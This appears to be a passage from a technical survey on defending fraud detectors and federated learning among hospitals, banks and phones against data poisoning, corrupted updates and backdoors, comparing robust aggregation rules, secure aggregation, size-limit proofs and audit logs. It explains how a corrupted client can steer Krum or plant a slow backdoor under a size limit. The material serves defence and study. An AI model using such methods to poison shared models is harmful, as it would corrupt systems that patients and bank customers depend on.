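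Some companies retrain when performance drops instead of on fixed dates. *SHERLOCK* (2025), a system for managing risk in online shopping, retrains when the seven-day average of its main performance measure falls by 5%. This makes the timing harder to predict, but accepted frauds don't lower measured performance until someone discovers them.

### Checking accepted payments at random

If analysts check only flagged payments, the bank learns little about the frauds its detector misses. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that measures of a detector's performance become biased when the detector's own decisions determine which labels arrive. Checking a random sample of accepted payments reduces this bias.

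Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, uses such checks to decide which payments a detector may approve without an analyst. The condition is:

U + L × a ≤ α

U is a cautious upper estimate of the fraud rate, based on the random checks. L is the most the bank assumes the rate can rise per day, a is the average age of the checked payments in days, and α is the highest fraud rate the bank will accept. If U is 0.3%, L is 0.01 percentage points and α is 0.5%, the detector may approve payments automatically when a is 20 days, but not when it is 30.

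The bank has to choose L itself. Deng proves that without some assumption about how fraud changes, no amount of past checking can guarantee the current fraud rate, because the labels of the newest payments haven't arrived yet. The guarantee also applies only to a fixed detector. After each retraining, the bank would have to check new payments, or rescore the ones it had already checked with the new model, provided it had kept them out of training.

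In simulations on three public datasets, assuming no change in risk, the detector could handle 67% to 84% of payments automatically. Analysts had to review 24% to 46% of payments, including the random checks. With too few random checks, the bank had to wait longer to automate decisions, while too many eventually increased the analysts' workload.

Random checks are better at measuring the overall fraud rate than at finding a small attack. If the Italian bank had checked 1% of its payments at random, it would have had a 42% to 68% chance of picking at least one of the 55 to 114 accepted frauds. Even by a simplified version of Deng's method, a bank must check about 3,000 payments and find no fraud to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. The accepted frauds in the experiment were rarer than that, at one or two in every 10,000 payments. A bank could improve its chances of finding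 an attack by checking more of the payments that a fraudster has to make, such as large first payments to a new recipient, but it would have to correct for this when estimating the overall rate.

### Limiting what one account contributes

Bursztein advises capping the share of training data that any small group of users can supply, but this works less well for bank fraud detectors. In the limited-knowledge tests, the fraudster poisoned the data with an average of two to four payments per victim over two months. A cap low enough to exclude these would also exclude most of any active customer's payments.

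A more promising measure is for the bank to limit how many payments to the same new account enter the training data, whichever customers they come from. A fraudster would then need more accounts to receive the money, and these may be hard to get. Tan and colleagues report that when the price of new accounts rose on the platform they studied, over 60% of fraudsters gave up buying them. This limit would not have helped in the Italian experiment, where the simulated fraudster could use a new recipient for every payment at no cost.

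### Comparing each new model with an older one

In the invented example, the original detector would have flagged the payments of €840 and €910, which the retrained ones accepted. A bank can look for such cases by running an old model on recent payments and checking those that it flags but the new model accepts. The old model should be several months old, because a slow attack may change the detector very little from one retraining to the next. The bank also has to leave unconfirmed payments out of the customer history it gives the old model, or the accepted frauds will make later ones score as normal there too.

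Many differences between the two scores will have innocent causes, such as rising prices or a new payment service, so the bank can start with the payments where the scores differ most and a large sum went to a recent recipient. This comparison may miss the first fraud of an attack, because that fraud could have fooled the old model too.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this comparison on a poisoned fraud detector. Paladini and colleagues simulated the kind of gradual attack that such a test would need. The test could also measure how many genuine payments an analyst would have to check for each fraud found.

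The bank can also keep some artificial frauds out of training and add them to the fixed "golden" dataset that Bursztein recommends for testing each new model. If the new model accepts more of these frauds than the old one did, the bank can keep using the old model while it investigates the payments added since the last retraining.

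## Federated learning among a handful of hospitals

Hospitals usually train shared models in small groups. In FLamby, a public collection of medical datasets for testing federated learning, each of the seven datasets comes from two to six institutions. If one hospital in a group of four sends a corrupted update, a quarter of the clients are corrupted, and the server can inspect only the updates to detect it.

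Computer scientists call a client "Byzantine" if it might send anything, whether through malice or malfunction. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single corrupted client can force any weighted average to any value, as hospital A did in the earlier example by sending −11.5. They proposed a robust aggregation rule called Krum.

### Seven alternatives to averaging

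In the table, n is the number of clients, f is the number of corrupted clients the server is designed to withstand, and u₁ to uₙ are the updates. Each update is a list with one number per parameter, and ‖a − b‖ is the straight-line distance between updates a and b.

| Rule | Combined update |
|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | For each parameter, the middle value of u₁ to uₙ |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, drop the f largest and f smallest values and average the other n − 2f |
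| Krum | The one update with the lowest score, where score(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to uᵢ |
| Multi-Krum | The average of the m updates with the lowest Krum scores, often with m = n − f |
| Bulyan | Pick n − 2f updates by repeated use of Krum, then for each parameter average the n − 4f values nearest the median |
| Geometric median | The point z that minimises Σ ‖z − uᵢ‖ |
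| Centred clipping | Start at a point v and repeat: v ← v + (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖uᵢ − v‖) |

The median and trimmed mean, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, treat each parameter separately. Krum compares whole updates and ignores the furthest ones. Otherwise, one corrupted client could send an extreme update to shift the group's centre, and a second could collude by sending an update at the new centre. Bulyan, as *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, uses both approaches. Centred clipping keeps every update but lets each pull the result no further than a distance τ in one step.

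### One corrupted update among four hospitals

Suppose hospitals A, B and C send +0.3, +0.1 and +0.2 for a single parameter, as before, and a fourth hospital, D, sends −9. If every hospital has equal weight, the average of all four updates is −2.1, while the average of the three honest updates is +0.2.

In order, the four values are −9, +0.1, +0.2 and +0.3. The median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two, so here it is +0.15. It would be the same if D sent −9,000 instead. Whatever D sends, the median stays between +0.15 and +0.25.

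For centred clipping, suppose the server starts at v = 0 and sets τ to 0.25.

| Hospital | Update | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +0.25 |
| B | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| C | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| D | −9 | −0.25 |
| Average | −2.1 | +0.075 |

The server moves v to 0.075, measures the distances again from there, and repeats. The next result is 0.106, and v eventually settles at about 0.117. D still lowers the result, but by no more than any other hospital could.

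### How many hospitals each rule needs

Krum needs n ≥ 2f + 3 clients, so it takes at least five hospitals to withstand one corrupted one. With four, each update's score counts only its nearest neighbour. D could then send +0.301, almost a copy of A's update. A and D would have the lowest scores, so Krum would output about +0.3. D could do this in every round to choose which hospital the model follows.

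Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3 hospitals to tolerate f attackers, or seven hospitals for one attacker. The reason is clearest in the slightly stricter version in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), which averages only n − 4f − 2 values at the end and so would have none to average with six hospitals and one attacker.

The other rules need only an honest majority (n > 2f). No rule works for four hospitals if two are corrupted, because the server can't distinguish the honest pair from the corrupted one.

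| Rule | 4 hospitals, 1 corrupted | 6 hospitals, 1 corrupted | 6 hospitals, 2 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trimmed mean | Same as median | Yes | Same as median |
| Krum and Multi-Krum | No | Yes | No |
| Bulyan | No | No | No |
| Geometric median | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Centred clipping | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The trimmed mean turns into the median whenever trimming leaves only two values.

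Krum's limit depends on the version. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) both count one more neighbour and prove that this version tolerates any minority of corrupted clients, so it would be valid for four hospitals. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use the same version for the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. They measure a rule by the worst possible value of:

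‖result − honest average‖² / average squared distance of honest updates from their average

For four hospitals with one corrupted, this is at most 8.7 for Krum and 5.8 for Multi-Krum by their formulas, and no rule can get below 0.5. These limits on the damage don't rule out D's trick. In the example, the new version of Krum still outputs +0.3 when D copies A.

The limits also grow as honest hospitals differ more from one another. Both Blanchard and colleagues and Yin and colleagues assume in their proofs that all honest clients draw their data from the same population. Hospitals treat different patients and use different equipment, so tests on real hospital data matter more here than the proofs.

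### Tests on three real groups of hospitals

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) compared plain averaging with all seven rules on three FLamby datasets, keeping the real division of patients between sites.

| Dataset | Sites | Largest site's share | Smallest site's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | 40.9% (Cleveland) | 6.2% (Switzerland, 30 patients) |
| Breast cancer survival | 6 regions | 28.6% (US Northeast) | 4.6% (Canada, 40 patients) |
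| Skin lesions | 6 centres | 53.4% (centre 0) | 1.9% (centre 5, 351 images) |

The study covers 54,214 training runs. Each site and each pair of sites took a turn as the attacker. The attacks included wrong labels, reversed updates, random noise, and updates designed to look honest. Malkani tested most rules both with equal weights and with weights based on each site's number of records.

With one attacker, plain averaging with equal weights lost an average of 8.8 points on the breast cancer data and 9.4 on the skin lesions. The robust rules lost 1.5 to 2.9 points on the breast cancer data and 2.2 to 5.5 on the skin lesions. They hardly helped on the heart data, where accuracy under attack was 64.3% with plain averaging, 64.4% with the median, 64.1% with the geometric median and 65.0% with centred clipping, all with equal weights.

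### A site with more than half of the data

Giving larger hospitals more weight usually makes an average more accurate. The server can weight a median too, by sorting the values from lowest to highest and adding up the hospitals' shares of the data until the total reaches half. The value at that point is the weighted median.

Centre 0 has 53.4% of the skin-lesion data, so its value is always the weighted median, for every parameter. The other five centres have 46.6% between them, so when the weights are added up from the lowest value to the highest, the total always passes half at centre 0's value. The same happens with a weighted geometric median.

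This does harm even when every centre is honest. At centre 1, accuracy was 74.3% with weighted averaging but 43.1% with the weighted median. Centres 1 to 5 gained at most 0.7 points on their own patients by taking part. When centre 0 attacked, the model trained with the weighted median did little better than random guessing. Weighted centred clipping also failed under attack, because centre 0 could outweigh the other centres at every step.

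One hospital can end up with a majority of the data when another leaves the group. No hospital in the heart group has a majority, but if Cleveland drops out, Hungary holds 59.9% of the remaining data. A hospital could also gain a majority by overstating its record count, as in the earlier example. Malkani's tests assume that no hospital does this.

It is safer to select or trim the updates first, counting each hospital once, and then weight only what is left. Centre 0's attack did only 3.0 points of damage when the trimmed mean was applied this way, and 1.7 points with Multi-Krum.

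### Separating lost data from attack damage

When a large hospital attacks, the group also loses the honest data that hospital would have contributed. A test that only compares accuracy before and after the attack blames the defence for both losses. Malkani separated them by training a third model without the attacker:

total change = (model without the hospital − normal model) + (attacked model − model without the hospital)

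The first bracket is the effect of losing the data, and the second is the effect of the attack. The remaining hospitals trained on the same records in the same order in every run, except when the attack was random noise, so chance had little effect on the comparison.

The table shows the changes on the skin-lesion data when centre 0 attacked, in percentage points.

| Rule | Lost data | Attack |
|---|---|---|
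| Averaging | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Median | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Trimmed mean | −9.1 | −2.3 |
| Geometric median | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Centred clipping | −10.4 | −2.9 |
| Multi-Krum | −13.5 | +2.0 |
| Weighted median | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Weighted geometric median | −14.6 | −19.5 |
| Weighted centred clipping | −15.6 | −16.1 |

The median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because centre 0's data was missing, and only 2.3 to 3.8 because of the attack. Someone who saw only the total drop might have discarded a defence that was working. Multi-Krum did slightly better under attack than without centre 0, because it rejected the bad update and used centre 3's instead, which it normally left out.

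These figures leave out the attack that is hardest to distinguish from honest updates. Malkani built it partly from the attacker's own honest update, so including it would have put back some of the missing data and distorted the comparison. A careful attacker could therefore do more damage than these figures show.

Malkani concludes that groups should keep weights out of the filtering step. This is clearly right for the skin-lesion group, but the heart data is less clear. When Cleveland attacked, the ordinary median lost 19.1 points, all from missing data, while the weighted median lost 8.8 points, 4.5 from missing data and 4.3 from the attack. A group whose largest member holds well below half of the data might reasonably prefer the weighted version, as long as it rechecks the shares whenever a hospital leaves.

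### Whose patients pay for robustness

A robust rule lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks, because it reduces the influence of honest hospitals that look unusual. The table shows accuracy when the server was defending against an attacker but none was present. The skin lesion score weights every lesion type equally, however rare.

| Rule | Heart, average | Heart, worst hospital | Skin, overall | Skin, worst centre |
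|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 70.9% | 66.6% | 49.6% | 43.8% |
| Weighted averaging | 74.3% | 63.0% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Median | 72.8% | 69.8% | 44.3% | 37.1% |
| Weighted median | 73.8% | 58.8% | 48.9% | 33.5% |
| Centred clipping | 73.4% | 70.7% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| Weighted centred clipping | 74.7% | 61.6% | 54.6% | 48.8% |

In the heart group, the smallest hospital, Switzerland, sent the most unusual updates. The ordinary median gave it about half the influence it would have had under equal weighting, and the weighted median gave it none. But less influence didn't always mean worse results. With the ordinary median, every hospital scored at least 69.8%, higher than the lowest score with averaging.

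In the skin-lesion group, the large centres were the unusual ones. Under the geometric median, Centre 0 had only about 8% of the influence despite holding more than half of the images, while the smallest centre had more than a quarter of the influence. The method raised accuracy at the smallest centre from 76.6% to 91.3% but made results worse for patients elsewhere, and the overall score fell from 49.6% to 44.2%.

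Krum reduced performance the most because it uses only one hospital's update in each round. On the breast cancer data, it chose Canada, which had 40 patients, more than four times as often as if every site were chosen equally often. The model's score for ranking patients by survival fell from 82.0 to 69.0. Centred clipping with equal weights barely reduced performance on any of the three datasets. It also performed well on the heart and skin data when the largest hospital attacked, so it seems the best starting point for a small group.

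Average accuracy can also hide harm to one hospital. In the heart group, an attack using updates close to the honest ones had little effect on average accuracy. But with median aggregation, it lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points, compared with 0.3 with plain averaging. A group therefore needs to check accuracy at each hospital.

One proposed way to handle unusual but honest updates is to average the updates in random groups of two or more before applying a robust rule. This requires more than twice as many groups as attackers. Four hospitals make only two pairs, which is too few to withstand even one attacker.

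Malkani used simple models, so the main patterns still need checking on larger neural networks. The breast cancer test data includes only 32 deaths, which makes the results for single regions unreliable.

### Noisy scans in a model for radiotherapy

*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) tested the median on a larger network, with about 27 million parameters. The network turns an MRI scan of the brain into a synthetic CT scan, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy without exposing the patient to the radiation of a real CT scan. Four centres, each with 14 to 29 patients, trained the model, and a fifth, centre E, only tested it.

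The researchers mixed random noise into one centre's scans at a time. The next table shows the average error at centre E in Hounsfield units, the brightness scale for CT scans. Without poisoning, averaging gave an error of 107 and the median gave 109.

| Poisoned centre | Patients | Averaging, 100% noise | Median, 100% noise | Averaging, 10% noise | Median, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 192 | 115 | 111 | 111 |
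| B | 14 | 223 | 111 | 104 | 108 |
| C | 21 | 624 | 124 | 119 | 109 |
| D | 29 | 787 | 131 | 121 | 109 |

At 100% noise, averaging made the model useless, while the median kept the error fairly close to normal. Even with the median, the error at centre C was about 30 units above normal when centre D's scans were pure noise.

Across all the centres tested, the median beat averaging in every comparison at 50% and 100% noise, but in only 11 of 16 at 10%. Raggio and colleagues suggest that light noise looks like the ordinary differences between scanners. Another likely reason is that the median's error was slightly higher at four of the five centres without poisoning. Averaging won only when centre A or B was poisoned. These have the fewest patients, so poisoning them probably did less damage. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between patients.

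Light corruption is still a concern because errors in a synthetic scan can carry over into the calculated radiation dose. The scan may look anatomically normal, and routine checks may miss brightness values that are slightly wrong throughout.

### Backdoors from a partner hospital

A partner hospital could also plant a backdoor, and the detection methods described earlier can't find it without access to that hospital's images. *Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors in a model that classifies medical images by matching them to text descriptions. Five simulated clients trained the model on tissue slides, CT images of organs, and images of kidney cells.

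With plain averaging, the trigger's success rate was 99.9% on tissue slides and 100% on kidney cells. But accuracy on ordinary tissue slides fell from 84.7% to 18.7%, which any hospital would notice. The results were also identical at all three attack strengths. The model may have been giving the same answer to almost every image, in which case the high success rate is weak evidence that the trigger itself worked.

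The result is more worrying for FedProx, a training method that discourages each client from moving far from the shared model. On tissue slides, the trigger still worked 51% to 56% of the time, but accuracy stayed at about 76%, roughly what it was before the attack, so a hospital that tested this model on its own patients would see nothing wrong.

In another method, FedPer, each hospital trains its own copy of the model's last part and doesn't share it. With FedPer, the trigger worked on only 9% to 11% of tissue slides and on none of the organ images, but on all of the kidney cells. Keeping part of the model local may help, but not reliably.

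Fime and colleagues tested no robust aggregation rules. Such rules should stop the crudest method, in which one client sends a hugely enlarged update to replace the whole model in a single round. A patient attacker could instead send small changes over many rounds, and the median's weakness against light noise suggests that some would get through. Malkani's tests don't answer this question either, because all the attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy.

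### Whether hospitals bound by contract need these defences

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk among institutions such as hospitals and banks, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. It also reports that poisoned data had no effect in such a group, even with plain averaging. A 2026 security analysis, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, instead treats federated learning across hospitals as known to be vulnerable.

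The first argument is reasonable when the threat is deliberate sabotage by a hospital. A hospital has a reputation to lose, its partners know who it is, and it can't join under many false names. But a contract does little to stop an intruder who has taken over a hospital's computer, or an employee with a grievance.

It also doesn't prevent accidents. Malkani lists hardware faults, badly calibrated scanners and mistakes in converting labels as possible causes of corrupted updates. If a hospital's software swaps the codes for "benign" and "malignant", the swap has the same effect on the shared model as a deliberate label-flipping attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a server can't distinguish a fault from an untargeted attack.

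The finding about poisoned data doesn't carry over to small groups because it concerns federations of up to 100 institutions, where one bad member has little influence. In the synthetic CT study, one bad member out of four was enough to ruin the model, but only with extreme noise. At 10% noise, the model remained usable with plain averaging.

Suppose each of four hospitals independently has a 2% chance per year of a serious fault or break-in. The chance that at least one is affected in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, while the chance that two or more are affected is only about 0.2%. Defending against one corrupted hospital is therefore a sensible minimum. But if all four use the same software supplier, a single faulty release could corrupt every update at once, and no aggregation rule can help when all the updates are corrupted.

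Protection against one bad update is worth having even if attacks are very unlikely, since centred clipping had almost no downside in Malkani's tests. The main obstacle is that the server has to see each hospital's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

Contracts can still be useful after something goes wrong if the group can establish which hospital was responsible. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, 2026) combines a check for unusual updates and a robust rule with a shared log that holds a fingerprint of every update. If the hospitals also keep the updates themselves, they can use the log to confirm who sent a bad one and retrain without it. Excluding the hospital should be a last resort, because its own patients may suffer too. In Malkani's heart data, leaving the group lowered one hospital's accuracy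 on its own patients by up to 34.4 points.

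## Federated learning among banks that hide their updates

Payments that look normal to each bank can reveal fraud when several banks compare them. Banks therefore have a reason to train fraud detectors together, but they also compete with one another and have to keep their customers' payments confidential.

Swift, a cooperative that carries payment messages for more than 11,500 institutions, tested federated learning with 13 financial institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo (Swift, 2025). The shared model, trained on ten million artificial transactions, was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Artificial transactions can't show how well the model would find real fraud, so Swift planned a second phase with real ones.

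*Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) described the planned design. The server would run inside protected hardware, and a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation would hide from it which bank had contributed what. Neither the article nor Swift explains what would happen if a bank sent a corrupted update.

Even an honest bank would damage the shared model if a fraudster poisoned its training data, as happened in the Italian experiment, where the bank accepted fraudulent transactions and then trained on them.

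PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026) reports that five banks in Singapore have begun pooling transaction data to identify scams. Whoever runs such a pool can inspect every record, which is impossible under secure aggregation.

### How masks hide three banks' updates

An update contains less information than the payments behind it, but Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, point out that researchers have reconstructed training data from updates. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the total:

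1. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, called a mask.
2. One bank in the pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.
3. Each bank sends the server its masked update.
4. The server adds up the masked updates. Every mask occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel.

In this example, three banks send updates for a single parameter.

| Bank | Update | Mask of A and B | Mask of A and C | Mask of B and C | Sent to server |
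|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +5 | +2 | | +7.3 |
| B | +0.1 | −5 | | +7 | +2.1 |
| C | +0.2 | | −2 | −7 | −8.8 |
| Total | +0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |

The server divides 0.6 by three and gets the correct average, 0.2. Real protocols use new masks for every parameter, and whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. Every masked value is then equally likely, so it reveals nothing about the update behind it. The protocol also lets the remaining banks remove a bank's masks if its connection fails.

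If A and B work together, they can still find C's update by subtracting their own from the total. A larger group makes this harder, because all the other banks would have to collude.

### Why the server can't take a median

Suppose C sends −9 instead of +0.2. Its masked value becomes −18, and the total falls to −8.6. The server can see that the total is odd, but it can't tell which bank is responsible, because with wrap-around a masked value of −18 is no more suspicious than −8.8. A subtler attack might not even make the total look odd. The server also can't use the median, Krum or the other robust aggregation rules, because they need the individual updates.

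The banks could in principle calculate a median on encrypted updates, but Lycklama and colleagues consider that this takes too much computation to be practical. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the reason. A program that works on hidden numbers can't take shortcuts that depend on those numbers, because the shortcuts would reveal something about them. Even comparing two values becomes slow, and a median needs many comparisons for every parameter.

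One response that needs little computation is to ask each client to shrink its update to an agreed size before masking it, though a malicious client can skip this step. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses this method for hospitals that share a model of brain recordings, but explicitly claims no protection against poisoning or backdoors.

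### What a size limit achieves with twelve banks

A limit that the server can enforce is much more useful. Suppose twelve banks have equal weight and no update may be longer than τ, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes. If one bank replaces its honest update u with a corrupted update u′, the average moves by:

‖u′ − u‖/12 ≤ (‖u′‖ + ‖u‖)/12 ≤ 2τ/12 = τ/6

For a single parameter with τ = 0.3, a bank does the most damage by sending −0.3 when its honest update was +0.3, which lowers the average by 0.05.

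Without a limit, one bank could move the average anywhere, as hospital A could in the three-hospital example.

The bound of τ/6 assumes that all banks have equal weight. If banks are weighted by their number of records, one with 40% of the records can move the average by up to 0.8τ. A group that weights its members by size should therefore apply the limit after weighting, although this also restricts what its largest honest member can contribute.

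### Proving that a hidden update is small

A bank can prove that its update is within the limit without revealing the update. It first sends the server a commitment, which hides the update from the server and prevents the bank from changing it later. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed update is within the limit and reveals nothing else about it.

Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, use a proof based on the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. To show that a hidden number x is no larger than a limit B, the bank finds four whole numbers that satisfy:

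B² = x² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²

If B is 10 and x is 7, the four squares must add up to 10² − 7² = 51, and 7² + 1² + 1² + 0² does. If x is 11, they would have to add up to −21, which is impossible. For a whole update, the sum of its squared parameters replaces x². The bank must also prove that none of the hidden numbers is large enough to wrap around, since the equation could otherwise hold even when the update exceeds the bound.

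Producing the proofs takes most of the computing time. With about 1,000 parameters, Ma and colleagues measured roughly 1 second of proof time per client on one thread of an Apple M4 chip, and each client sent 166 KB. With about 16,000 parameters, proof time rose to 15 seconds and the data sent to 660 KB, while encrypting the update took less than 0.2 seconds. Each client spends nearly half of the proof time showing that it followed the encryption protocol, because a client that breaks the protocol could scramble the total.

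Ma and colleagues designed their system for small models, and 15 seconds per round is practical for a bank with a small fraud detector. If the time kept growing in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with a million parameters would need about 15 minutes per round on one thread.

They also designed it for large numbers of clients. In their tests, a committee of 512 clients helps to decrypt the total, and twelve banks can't form a committee that large. *EIFFeL* (2021), which removes updates that fail a check, may suit banks better. With 100 clients, it took 2.4 seconds per round to train a classifier of handwritten digits. According to Ma and colleagues, each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients. This makes EIFFeL impractical for thousands of phones, but the extra work is small with only twelve banks.

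Lycklama and colleagues' system, RoFL, adds size proofs to ordinary masking. For an update of 8,192 parameters, a client took 5.5 seconds to prove that every parameter was within the limit, and the server took 0.57 seconds to check the proof. The proof added about 1 MB to an encrypted update of about 0.5 MB.

### How a small backdoor gets past the limit

A bank that stays within the limit can still push the model in the same direction in every round. In a group of twelve equally weighted banks, one member could push the model by a total of nearly 17τ over 100 rounds. The honest banks' updates usually counteract this, because their own payments contradict what the attacker is teaching the model. But if the backdoor concerns a kind of payment that the honest banks almost never see, their data won't correct it.

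Lycklama and colleagues tested this with image classifiers. They chose some targets that were common in the honest clients' data and some that were rare, such as sevens written in the European style. Without a size limit, one client could plant a backdoor in a single round by enlarging its update 30 to 100 times. The limit stopped this attack, even for rare targets.

The limit was much less effective against a client that took part in every round. The backdoor's success rate stayed below 10% for common targets, but for rare ones it reached 50% after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and after 500 rounds on CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding an artificial trigger to common images worked about as well as using rare targets, because the trigger made the images rare. Training normally on poisoned data also worked, so the attacker didn't need to design a special update.

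The researchers consider this tolerable for very large groups, where the server picks clients at random and an attacker would rarely take part in many rounds. Banks can't rely on that, because each bank in a group of twelve would normally take part in every round. One bank would also make up 8.3% of the clients, compared with 2.5% to 3.3% in these tests.

A tighter limit isn't a good answer, because fraud is rare and a new kind may at first affect only one bank. A limit strict enough to stop the model from learning one bank's unusual examples would also stop it from learning about that fraud.

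Some newer systems check more than the size of an update. *SLVR* (2025) tests how each hidden update affects accuracy on other clients' validation data, and *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) includes a proof that an update points in roughly the same direction as a public reference. Both checks should make crude attacks harder. But a backdoor that doesn't change the model's predictions on ordinary payments might pass the accuracy check, and a small change added to an honest update barely alters its direction.

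### Letting the server inspect the updates

Trusted hardware is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. The banks can verify which program it is running, and they encrypt their updates so that only this program can open them. The program can then combine the updates using a median or centred clipping and release only the result. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite one such system, SEAR.

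Trusted hardware makes robust aggregation possible with little extra computation, but the banks have to trust the chip's manufacturer and check the program that runs on it. A flaw in the hardware could expose every bank's updates at once. Dave and Santhanagopalan describe a design that combines trusted hardware with secure aggregation. If the banks mask their updates before sending them, the program inside the hardware sees only masked values and can't take a median. For robust aggregation, the banks have to let the program see each separate update unmasked.

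Banks may also be willing to show their updates to a neutral operator, as long as their competitors can't see them. Lesaignoux and colleagues designed a protocol for this case, in which the banks don't have to take the operator's word for the result:

1. Each bank sends its update to the server and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The server measures how closely each update's direction matches that of the group as a whole.
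3. It drops the updates below a threshold and averages the rest.
4. It publishes a proof that it did all this correctly, using every update submitted on time.

The researchers chose this rule because proving a median or Krum would take a lot of computation. In tests under several attacks, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average, and the server could produce the proofs within minutes. However, the rule checks only an update's direction, so a bank could pass with a greatly enlarged update. The group would also need a size limit, which is easy to apply when the server sees the updates. Using the group's average similarity as the threshold can also exclude up to half of the banks when all of them are honest.

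### Comparing groups and testing the shared model

Twelve banks could also split into four groups of three, with separate masks for each group. The server gets four totals and takes the median of the four group averages. If one bank sends −9 and the rest send +0.2, its group's average is about −2.9, but the median is still +0.2.

Grouping the banks avoids computationally heavy proofs, but it weakens both privacy and robustness. In a group of three, two banks that learn the group's total can together work out the third's update. Two corrupted banks in different groups spoil half of the averages, which is too many for a median to withstand. Dividing the banks into six pairs would withstand two corrupted banks, but either bank in a pair could then find its partner's update by subtracting its own from the pair's total.

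Whatever protocol the banks use, they can test each new shared model before adopting it. If they use a common test set, they can all check the same result and keep the previous model if accuracy drops. The set can't easily include real customers' payments, and artificial payments may miss real kinds of fraud. A malicious member would also know what is in the set and could design an attack that doesn't change how the model classifies those payments.

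Each bank can test the shared model privately on its own confirmed frauds and vote on whether to accept it, so one dishonest bank has only one vote. These tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger no honest bank has seen, and they can't show who planted it.

### Tracing a bad update to a bank

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts make deliberate poisoning unlikely among institutions. But a contract is a weaker deterrent if nobody can establish who broke it, and secure aggregation hides the most direct evidence, which is each bank's individual update.

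The server can narrow the search for an attacker by averaging the banks' updates in groups of three, then rearranging the groups in the next round so that no two banks are together again. If one bank attacks in both rounds and its group's average looks wrong each time, it is the only bank in both suspicious groups. An attacker that skips some rounds, or makes changes too small to stand out, would be harder to find this way.

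Commitments provide better evidence. In each round, every bank can sign a commitment to its update, together with the round number, and add it to a shared log like the one proposed for hospitals. If the shared model later proves faulty, the contract can require the banks to open their commitments for an independent auditor. A guilty bank can't substitute a harmless update, because it wouldn't match the commitment. The auditor can then compare the individual updates, which the server couldn't do during training, without showing them to the other banks.

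Lesaignoux and colleagues also describe anonymous signatures, which prove that a message came from some member of the group without showing which one. These protect privacy, but banks that want to trace a bad update to its sender should use ordinary signatures.

A bank can send a bad update without meaning to. If the bank has kept its training data and settings, and its training is exactly repeatable, the auditor can rerun the training. A result that matches the update suggests that the bank followed the procedure and that the problem lies in its data, perhaps because a fraudster got payments past its detector. Otherwise, the likely cause is faulty software, a break-in or deliberate tampering.

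The contract should also set out what evidence justifies an audit and what the auditor may disclose. Otherwise a bank could use a false complaint to learn about a rival's customers.

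## Federated learning across millions of devices

Some companies train models on their users' phones. Google, for example, does this for the model that suggests the next word on its keyboard, Gboard. A health app could learn from its users' watches in the same way. This is cross-device federated learning, and it differs from training among banks mainly in scale. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives a realistic example of 10 million phones, from which the server picks 100 to 1,000 at random in each round.

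A single phone therefore has little influence, and an attacker needs many. Research on attacks often ignores this. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, point out that leading attack papers assume the attacker controls up to 25% of the clients. For an app with a billion installations, that means up to 250 million phones.

### The price of a compromised phone

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone an attacker could buy and modify costs about $25, so 250 million would cost more than $6 billion. Renting a network of hacked phones might be cheaper, but the attacker would still have to evade antivirus software and rewrite the malicious code whenever the app changed. Anyone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords. An insider at the app company might be able to compromise a large share of the phones, but could probably take over the server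 too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

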